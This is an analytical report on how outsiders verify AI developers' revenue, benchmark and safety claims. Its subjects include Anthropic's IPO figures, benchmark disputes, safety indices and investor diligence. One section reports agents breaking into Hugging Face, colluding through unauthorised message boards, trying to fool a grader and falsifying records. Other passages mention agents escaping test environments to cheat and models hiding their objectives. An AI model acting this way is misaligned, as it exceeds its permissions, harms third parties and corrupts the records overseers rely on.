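A person familiar with the numbers told Semafor that counting the Azure sales gross would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue. In September 2026, Anthropic expected to exceed $65 billion in annualised revenue and OpenAI $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). If the $8 billion figure was still accurate then, the difference in accounting explains at most about a third of the gap between the two companies.

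The choice between gross and net booking also makes a substantial difference to Anthropic's reported revenue. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. That is about $8 billion. Net booking would have lowered Anthropic's total revenue without changing its profit. The reduction would have been about 10% if the cloud companies kept 20% of the marketplace revenue, and about 15% if they kept 30%.

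### Did Anthropic's run-rates hold up?

Before October 2026, outsiders had no official accounts to check Anthropic's revenue announcements against. *Anthropic's S-1*, Augment's guide for people trading shares in private companies, warned that companies define run-rate in different ways. According to The Decoder, Anthropic calculated its run-rate by multiplying four weeks of usage revenue by 13 and a month of subscription revenue by 12.

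The quarterly revenue in Anthropic's registration statement can be used to check its reported run-rates. If sales grow steadily, a run-rate from the middle of a quarter should be close to four times that quarter's revenue. The quarterly figures come from the filing and its first amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The run-rates for 2025 come from Anthropic's announcements at the time, and those for February and spring 2026 come from The State of AI.

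| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 | Run-rates given at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $5.5bn | Over $5bn (August) |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04bn | $8.2bn | About $9bn (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $18.9bn | $14bn (February); $19bn (March) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $46.2bn | About $47bn (spring) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $67.8bn | Over $65bn expected (early September) |

The run-rates agree well with the accounts. The largest difference is in the first quarter of 2026, when the February figure was well below the quarter's average because sales were speeding up. That figure understated revenue, which a company trying to exaggerate would not have done.

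In March 2026, Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the company had earned more than $5 billion since it began selling its models, and some sceptics took this as a sign that the run-rates were inflated. The filing gives revenue of $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.585 billion for 2025, which add up to $5.01 billion. The court statement and the run-rates could therefore both be true.

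Readers made the bigger mistakes. The State of AI described the $47 billion run-rate as a rise from around $10 billion in annual revenue a year earlier, but Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025 was less than half that. Someone probably mistook a year-end run-rate for the full year's revenue, which is easy to do when a company is growing so fast.

The test shows that Anthropic did its multiplication honestly, but it doesn't show that the revenue will last. Usage fees brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the other 21%. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. According to Fried, five customers accounted for about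 a quarter of the revenue.

Another 5–7% of the nine-month revenue, or about $1.7–2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules, some of whom may have been copying its models. These customers paid, so an auditor would have no reason to remove the money from the accounts. An investor might still leave it out of a forecast, since Anthropic may cut these customers off.

### The missing third quarter

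The accounts in the first filing, on October 26, covered the period through June. Anthropic had already shown investors a figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, and some people accused it of hiding the third-quarter results from the public. Mowshowitz replied that 26 days was too short to prepare full accounts to the standard of a registration statement, and predicted that the next amendment would include them.

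Anthropic filed that amendment on November 2, more than two weeks before it sold any shares. The final figure was $16.956 billion, slightly higher than investors had heard. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that growth had slowed to 47% from 144% in the previous quarter. A company trying to hide bad news would have wanted to hide this slowdown, but buyers could see it before the shares were sold.

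Profit for the same quarter depends heavily on the measure:

- Anthropic made a net loss of $23.3 billion. Nearly all of this, $21.9 billion, came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. As the company's valuation rose, so did the value of the shares it would owe the noteholders, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.
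- It made an operating loss of $567 million, which leaves out those changes.
- It made an adjusted operating profit of $2.46 billion, which also leaves out pay in shares and about $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations to charity.

The operating loss is probably the fairest summary of the three. Pay in shares reduces the other shareholders' stake in the company, so leaving it out makes the business look more profitable. But Anthropic has to show how the adjusted profit differs from the official figure because it appears in a registration statement, under a rule that dates from the telecom scandals. A startup that announces ARR in a press release doesn't have to do the same.

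### $637 billion or $1 trillion?

Anthropic has also committed to buying computing power, but estimates of the total vary. Fried quotes an investor who put it at $637 billion, while Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion. The first filing described individual contracts but left the total blank, so readers had to calculate it themselves.

The November 2 amendment put Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, and a later one raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Even an official total depends on which commitments it includes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of the earlier total is for arrangements that Anthropic or its suppliers can end, or that start only if certain conditions are met. Excluding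 these leaves about $682 billion. The official total also omits payments under contracts with no fixed price, which the amendment estimates at $150–175 billion. Adding them to the full $895.4 billion gives $1.05–1.07 trillion.

The timing of the payments matters more to an investor than the $895.4 billion total. About $70 billion is due within a year of September 30, when Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Roughly half of the total is due between 2031 and 2045. Some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, so the company has fixed bills for up to two decades, while its customers mostly pay by the month. An auditor can confirm that the contracts exist, but not that future demand will be high enough for Anthropic to afford them.

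### OpenAI and SpaceX

OpenAI had also filed for a public offering by June 2026, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026). Its shares are now expected to be listed in 2027, so the public still has only the company's announcements and leaked figures.

OpenAI's figures are consistent with each other. The Information reported first-quarter revenue of about $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion a year, and annualised revenue was about $25 billion in March. A growing company's annualised revenue in the last month of a quarter should be somewhat above the average for the quarter. But both figures became public through The Information, and no auditor has publicly vouched for either, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the one for Anthropic.

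SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion. Investors therefore have official accounts that include xAI's results, but they have to separate those results from those of SpaceX's rocket and satellite internet businesses. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, so a rise in SpaceX's AI-related revenue could mean that more people are paying for Grok or that Anthropic is renting more computing power.

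That contract appears in both companies' filings, so readers can compare them. When SpaceX filed to go public, Anthropic was paying it $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic now expects payments to reach $3.1 billion a month and total up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Fried's account of its filing. However, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so even at the higher rate SpaceX can count on only about $9.3 billion, less than a tenth of the $120.5 billion.

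### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that some of the same companies are Anthropic's shareholders, lenders and computing suppliers. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computers and resell its models. In November 2025, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. OpenAI has similar deals. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*, and OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

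Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends the money on its chips. The chip maker reports $10 billion of revenue and owns shares that it values at $10 billion. If the developer later fails, the shares become worthless, and the chip maker has in effect given the chips away. Lucent had the same problem when it lent Winstar money to buy Lucent equipment. Unlike loans, shares have no repayment date and the developer can't default on them, but the supplier's revenue is no more reliable.

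These deals cast more doubt on the suppliers' revenue than on the developers'. A cloud company that has invested in Anthropic may be getting its own money back when Anthropic pays it, whereas a law firm that pays Anthropic is spending money from outside these deals.

Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. At the end of June, the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, compared with the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. Its customers were therefore covering its running costs, including computing, and it had not spent most of its investors' money, whereas Winstar depended on loans.

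The comparison with Winstar is harder to dismiss for OpenAI. The Information put OpenAI's first-quarter operating margin at about −122%, or roughly $12.7 billion in costs on $5.7 billion in revenue. Even if some of those costs were non-cash, customers probably paid for only about half of OpenAI's spending, and investors, including its suppliers, paid for much of the rest.

In a memo to analysts in November 2025, Nvidia denied relying on vendor financing to increase its sales and argued that the companies it invests in raise most of their money elsewhere. Its investments in them came to about $3.7 billion that quarter, compared with revenue of $57 billion. This defense is convincing for 2025, but in February 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI's funding round.

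Defenders can also point to the shortage of computing power. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. By contrast, telecom carriers in 2001 were swapping capacity they could neither use nor resell. But demand for network capacity had also looked strong a few years before the telecom crash, and a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence that demand will last through a contract that runs into the 2030s.

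Suppliers' profits depend on these stakes too. In one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic stake than it earned from advertising, according to Rijo. While Anthropic was private, the value of such a stake depended on the prices other investors agreed to in funding rounds, so Amazon's shareholders were relying on those investors' due diligence, probably without knowing it.

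### What a public offering adds

Anthropic sold about 956 million shares at $83 each in its public offering on November 18, 2026, and existing shareholders sold another 24 million. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The offering gave outsiders their first official figures for revenue, losses and commitments, with definitions they could examine. Before that, even professional analysts lacked basic facts. In the second quarter of 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, PitchBook (2026) still listed founder control as an open question. According to the filing, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of the board.

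The offering also gave more people a reason to check the company's claims. SEC staff received a draft on June 1, nearly five months before the public saw it. The 22 underwriters had a legal duty to investigate, and that duty is stricter for figures no auditor has approved, such as a run-rate or a customer count.

Buyers in the offering had much less access than the lead investor in a private round, and they had little time. The prospectus was public for 23 days before the sale, and the third-quarter results were public for 16. Public offerings can also be hot markets, and demand for this one was so strong that it grew by about a third in a day. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed 825 million shares at $70 to $78. The company sold 155 million more shares than that, at a price above the range.

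Registration also doesn't mean that an auditor has approved every number. Anthropic's audited accounts end in December 2025, and its 2026 figures are unaudited, as is normal for a partial year. For most companies, the unaudited months account for a small part of all the revenue they have reported. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $5 billion in all the years before, so about 87% of the revenue it had ever reported was unaudited when the public bought its shares.

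## Outside checks of developers' capability and safety claims

Auditors do not check benchmark scores or safety statements, so outsiders who doubt such claims have to test the models, compare the company's documents or persuade the company to give them inside access. Capability claims are the easiest to check because a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and anyone who can use the model and see the tasks can rerun the test.

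These reruns mostly match the scores developers report. The research institute Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions, with its own results for leading models released between 2023 and 2025. Most pairs of scores were close, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. If a developer invented a GPQA score for a released model, its customers could soon find out.

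Honest testers can get different scores for the same model. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for a 2024 version of Claude, while Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%. Epoch suspected that differences in test setup caused the gap, but could not be sure because testers often don't publish their settings. Tests of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, are even more sensitive to setup. Anthropic found that hardware and time limits can change the scores, and noted that outside evaluators can't reserve dedicated machines as easily as a developer can. A gap of a few points between a developer's score and an outside evaluator's is therefore poor evidence that the developer exaggerated.

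### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

Two disputes in 2025 involved much larger gaps. In December 2024, OpenAI announced results for its unreleased o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems written for Epoch. The next-best model had solved only 2% of them. According to Candid.Technology, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said o3 could solve over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing time for each problem. OpenAI released o3 on April 16, 2025, and two days later Epoch published its own result of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

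The gap doesn't show that OpenAI lied. Its December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch article reposted by BusinessGhana. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing time, better supporting software or an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290. The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. Epoch's 10% is about 29 problems, and even if all 29 had been among the earlier 180, o3 would have solved only 16% of them.

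The model had changed too. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate test of reasoning, found that the released o3 did significantly worse than the December version, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI had thus measured its headline figure with a model and a computing budget that customers did not get.

For almost four months, the public had no way to check the 25% figure. During that time, on March 31, OpenAI announced a $40 billion funding round. Epoch's check came too late to help the round's investors, though they may have tried the model privately, and there is no sign that they relied on this score.

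Epoch was not fully independent either. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch still published a score less than half as high as the one OpenAI reported.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised its Maverick model's high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that score with a special version that people couldn't download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the special version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according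 to The Decoder (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025).

Meta had partly disclosed the difference by attributing the score to an "experimental chat version" in its announcement. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized entries. LMArena changed its policies afterwards.

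Outsiders discovered the switch within about a week, but they learned more only from an insider. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

### Flattering choices of test

A developer can also mislead people with accurate scores by publishing only those from tests on which its model does well. CAISI (2026), a US government center that evaluates AI models, looked for this when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, the model was about as good as US models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier.

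| Test | Are the questions public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Yes | 92% | 97% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| Software (PortBench) | No | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | No | 63% | 46% |

CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so that figure was accurate. A model may do better on public tests than on private ones because its training data included the public questions, or because its developer tuned it for them. But DeepSeek V4 might also be worse at the kinds of task in the private tests. Outsiders can seldom tell which explanation is right, because developers reveal so little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it studied adequately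 disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests.

CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones where DeepSeek did badly. But it is part of the US government, which competes with China in AI. CAISI also keeps PortBench secret. This stops developers from training their models on the questions, but it means other researchers can't check CAISI's result.

Independent evaluations of open models take a long time partly because evaluators need laborious, costly experiments to replicate known results, The Decoder reports. Even CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, includes some of the developer's own figures. An investor who has to decide within days of a launch may have only the developer's scores, unless she tests the model on her own tasks. A small private test would at least use questions the developer had never seen.

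### What outsiders can see of safety

Some safety claims are as easy to test as a benchmark score. If a company says its chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, anyone can test that by asking it for help with one. Outsiders can also check whether a company published a report it promised, though they may not be able to tell whether the report is accurate. They usually can't see whether a company monitors the models its own staff use, how many people work on safety, or how well it protects its models from theft.

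Tests of a released model's behavior reveal little about the models a company keeps for itself. Such tests can also miss harm that develops over months of conversation. In the index described below, OpenAI's models did well on safety benchmarks, but the company faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbot had contributed to users' suicides. If the allegations are true, standard tests with short questions would probably have missed the problem.

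### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers all these kinds of claims. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies across 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

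| Company | Grade in December 2025 | Grade in July 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

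Every company that answered the survey scored higher than every company that did not. Companies with good practices have more reason to answer, but answering also gives the experts information they can give credit for, and is itself one of the 37 indicators. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety.

By its own account, the index also can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. A good grade is therefore weak confirmation of what a company says about itself. A customer who reads Anthropic's safety reports and then treats its first place in the index as further evidence is partly counting the same evidence twice.

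Developers have objected that the index misses much of their work. Google DeepMind, for example, told the Guardian in 2025 that an earlier edition did not account for all of its safety efforts. The same is probably true of every company in the index, because the experts can't grade work they can't see, but companies could fix much of the problem by publishing more.

Another objection is that the index mixes safety practices with political views. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully. A single indicator can't explain the wide gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but this one is a reason not to treat the grades as a neutral measurement of risk.

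### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues measured only how much companies disclose. Their index gives a company one point for each of 100 indicators on which it publishes enough information. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford HAI, those two companies shared no information about the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks.

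Disclosure declined less than the fall in the average score implies. The 2025 edition added four companies with low scores (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney), and without them the average would have been 49. The researchers also replaced many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. But some companies did disclose less. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, drops large enough to suggest that their practices changed as well as the test.

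Participation figures also depend on which companies are counted. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a transparency report fell from 74% to 30%. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the number fell only from nine to seven. Anthropic and Mistral stopped participating, so the researchers compiled those two companies' reports from public information.

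Companies that write their own reports and discuss them with the researchers score considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part. Anthropic still scored higher than OpenAI, even though OpenAI submitted a report. Anthropic's disclosures earned all but two of the points OpenAI earned, and some others.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions before they buy. The index does not test this explanation. The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

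A company could earn points by describing serious risks that it has done little to reduce, so a high score does not mean that its models are safe.

### Promises compared with conduct

Checking companies against their public promises is a fairer test, because each company chose the standard it is held to. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish frameworks for handling severe risks. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) both signed, but neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

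Other companies have published safety reports late or not at all. In 2023, Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would report on the capabilities and limitations of all significant new models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro publicly available in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later, arguing that the March release was experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI, which had not made the 2023 promise, published its report on Grok 4 more than a month after releasing the model. A company can technically keep such a promise by choosing a convenient definition of "release" or "significant", just as it can choose a convenient definition of recurring revenue.

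Companies can also change a safety commitment before they have to act on it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to stop development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic, for example, replaced a commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending partly on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it.

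One reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops alone, less careful rivals may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Anthropic also changed its policy publicly, which is more honest than leaving up a promise it no longer intended to keep. But outsiders who relied on the original promise learned that the company could withdraw it when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

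Some promises are hard to judge even when the policy is public. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published their whistleblowing policies. Meta shared details of its policy in the survey, and reviewers thought it was reasonable, but they marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a former employee from criticizing it. Outsiders could see this conflict between policy and practice only because the dispute became public.

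### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of its AI agents when many of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, and OpenAI had publicly acknowledged the incident by July 22. It then let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes their findings.

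About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack. OpenAI at first reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test, according to The Decoder. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated grader worked so that they could fool it.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records it examined. The experiments were small and the falsifications were easy to spot. But companies use such records to find out what their models have done, so even an honest company could publish a false report if its models learned to falsify the records convincingly.

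The investigators had far more access than outsiders usually get, on terms that they had to agree with OpenAI:

- Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI.
- They could investigate seven agreed questions. These did not include how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread or whether OpenAI's own investigation was any good.
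- OpenAI supplied the data. The investigators could not search its systems themselves or run the main model involved.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so.
- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The investigators checked whether the data they received was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records, which it had selected itself. After they pointed out gaps, it invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. They then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

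The three people still had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some copies of the same model had used the agents' message board. METR warns that its analysis agents made several mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and that others probably remain.

METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and worried that a harsh report would discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledges that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but stands by its main conclusions. Auditors face a similar conflict, but they have a legal duty to examine a client's accounts, while METR had no right to examine anything. One critic complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

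The case also shows how much the safety index could miss. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, and its report ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. OpenAI later said that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. It isn't clear when OpenAI's staff noticed, but the experts who graded the company had no way to know about the message boards.

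### How disclosure can make a developer look worse

OpenAI acknowledged the Hugging Face incident quickly, but its victim already knew that something was wrong. Two other disclosures in 2026 took much longer. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June and that the government did not hear about it until September. Fortune reported that Philadelphia police criticized a two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported a false tip that one of its models had sent them. Such a delay doesn't necessarily mean that a company hid the problem, since it may not have noticed it. But a company that takes two months to notice what its model has done can't reliably promise that its models are under control.

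Most incidents harm nobody outside the company, so the public learns of them only if the company chooses to publish. Anthropic has reported cases in which its agents escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major developers, according to The Decoder. These reports are valuable because outsiders could hardly have discovered most of the incidents themselves. But because companies choose what to publish, the number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of how safe it is.

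Suppose two developers each have 40 incidents in a year. The first detects 20 and publishes all 20. The second detects 10 and publishes only the two that a victim had already noticed. Readers will see ten times as many incidents at the first developer, even though it monitors its models better and is more honest about its incidents.

Something similar happened in the Future of Life Institute's survey. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its outside testing related to its internal use of new models. It disclosed that the testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute criticized OpenAI for this and recommended that it assess such risks earlier. The criticism was fair, but companies that said nothing about the timing of their tests avoided it.

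METR has proposed that developers keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the developers' own investigations. That would make developers easier to compare if they all used the same definition of an incident. It would not help with incidents that a developer fails to detect, and a developer that expects bad publicity would still have a reason not to look hard for them.

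## Whether investor scrutiny can vouch for safety practices

Employees, customers and later investors may all treat venture funding as a sign that someone has verified a startup, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The argument against extending that trust to an AI developer's safety practices has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a boom, investors check companies' claims less.
2. Safety claims are harder to check than revenue claims.
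3. Investors lose less when a safety claim is false, because much of the harm falls on other people.
4. A large funding round or a high valuation is therefore little evidence that a developer's safety claims are true.

### Do investors check safety less in a boom?

The best measurements of diligence come from mostly small deals that closed before the AI boom. A fund that puts $5 billion into one developer can afford a team of specialists, and the developer may show them more than it shows any outside tester. Investors may therefore check the largest developers quite carefully, even in a boom.

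However, the conclusion hardly depends on the boom. If investors seldom examine safety in ordinary times, they have little safety checking to cut when they are in a hurry. A boom probably does more damage to revenue checks, which investors normally make. It may still weaken the bargaining position of an investor who wants to see a developer's test records, because the developer can turn to other funds.

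Funds publish almost nothing about what they ask developers about safety, but analysts who advise investors publish some of their criteria. In *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), PitchBook gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0 before the company's public filing and expected to revise it to between 5.5 and 8.5 afterwards. The open questions were about Anthropic's legal structure, the founders' voting power and the status of the trust that helps choose its board. These determine who controls the company, but they don't show whether its safety tests work.

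### Are safety claims really harder to check?

An investor who can see a developer's records can check claims about its conduct. But proof that a test took place doesn't show that it would have found a danger. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. As a result, the company may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned (whether they pursue the goals their developer intends), according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The models also do a growing share of the company's safety research. An investor with complete access would see Anthropic's own best measurements and would miss any danger those measurements miss.

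### Who loses when a safety claim is false

Suppose a developer worth $900 billion wrongly claims to have a danger under control. The mistake has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident that would destroy the company and do $2 trillion of damage to other people. A $20 million investigation would find the problem in time.

| Who benefits from the investigation | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Everyone, including shareholders | $2.9 billion |
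| All shareholders together | $900 million |
| A fund with 3% of the shares | $27 million |
| A fund with 1% of the shares | $9 million |

Investors in the largest AI developers can have good reason to check safety, but a fund with a 3% stake would pay for the investigation while most of the damage from a safety failure would fall on others. A small shareholder's failure to check is therefore mainly a free-riding problem.

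A smaller developer is more worrying. If the company were worth $1 billion and could cause the same accident, the investigation would be worth only $1 million to all its shareholders combined. None of them would pay for it, although it would still be worth about $2 billion to everyone else. Dyck and colleagues make the general point that even the amount of startup fraud that is best for investors is too much for society when outsiders bear some of the cost.

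A false safety claim can also make a company more profitable for a while. A developer that secretly skips a month of testing saves money and launches sooner, so an investor who discovered this might say nothing. Invented revenue, by contrast, means that investors paid more than the startup is worth. Anthropic itself acknowledged that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

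### What a funding round proves

Funding is evidence for a company's claim only if investors are less likely to fund companies whose claims are false. Suppose half of developers make true safety claims and half make false ones, and investors fund 95% of the first group and 90% of the second. Learning that a developer has been funded then increases the probability that its claims are true from 50% to 51%. If investors checked the claims well and funded only 20% of the second group, the probability would increase to 83%.

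These percentages are invented, and valuation could still be related to safety for other reasons. A valuable company can afford more safety staff, and journalists and regulators watch it more closely. But a customer who cares about staffing and outside scrutiny can check for them directly. If skipping safety work helped developers grow faster, investors might favor developers that falsely claimed to do it, and a high valuation would then be slight evidence against a developer's safety claims.

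### What makes revenue claims easier to trust

Investors sometimes miss false revenue for years, but four things help to expose it. Safety claims mostly lack them.

| | Revenue | Safety in late 2026 | Is anyone building it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | Accounting rules | Each developer largely writes its own policy | Partly, through the EU code and state laws |
| Independent auditors | Required for listed companies | No US state requires them yet | Illinois will from 2028 |
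| A later result that exposes falsehood | Cash fails to arrive | For rare disasters, usually nothing until one happens | Incident reports could partly fill the gap |
| A victim who can sue | The investor who overpaid | Shareholders, or people who can trace an injury to the model | Hardly; state attorneys general enforce the new laws |

The hardest problem to fix is the lack of a later result that would show whether a safety claim was true. If one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year and another has a 1 in 50 chance, their chances of getting through five years without one are about 99.5% and 90%. Someone who could not tell the two apart at the start would learn very little from five years without a disaster, though both companies might cite those years as evidence of safety.

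Smaller incidents are more common, so they could reveal a difference sooner. Aviation regulators study near misses for this reason. This works only if AI developers detect and report incidents consistently, and they do not yet do so.

### Why investors might care anyway

Investors have financial reasons to care about safety. Lawsuits can cost a careless developer a great deal, and California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly inadequate safeguards. Large customers can also demand evidence of safety. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year. A bank or hospital group spending that much could make its contract depend on an outside test.

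Customers don't always want more caution, though. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to allow some military and surveillance uses. Investors who cared only about sales might have preferred a more permissive policy.

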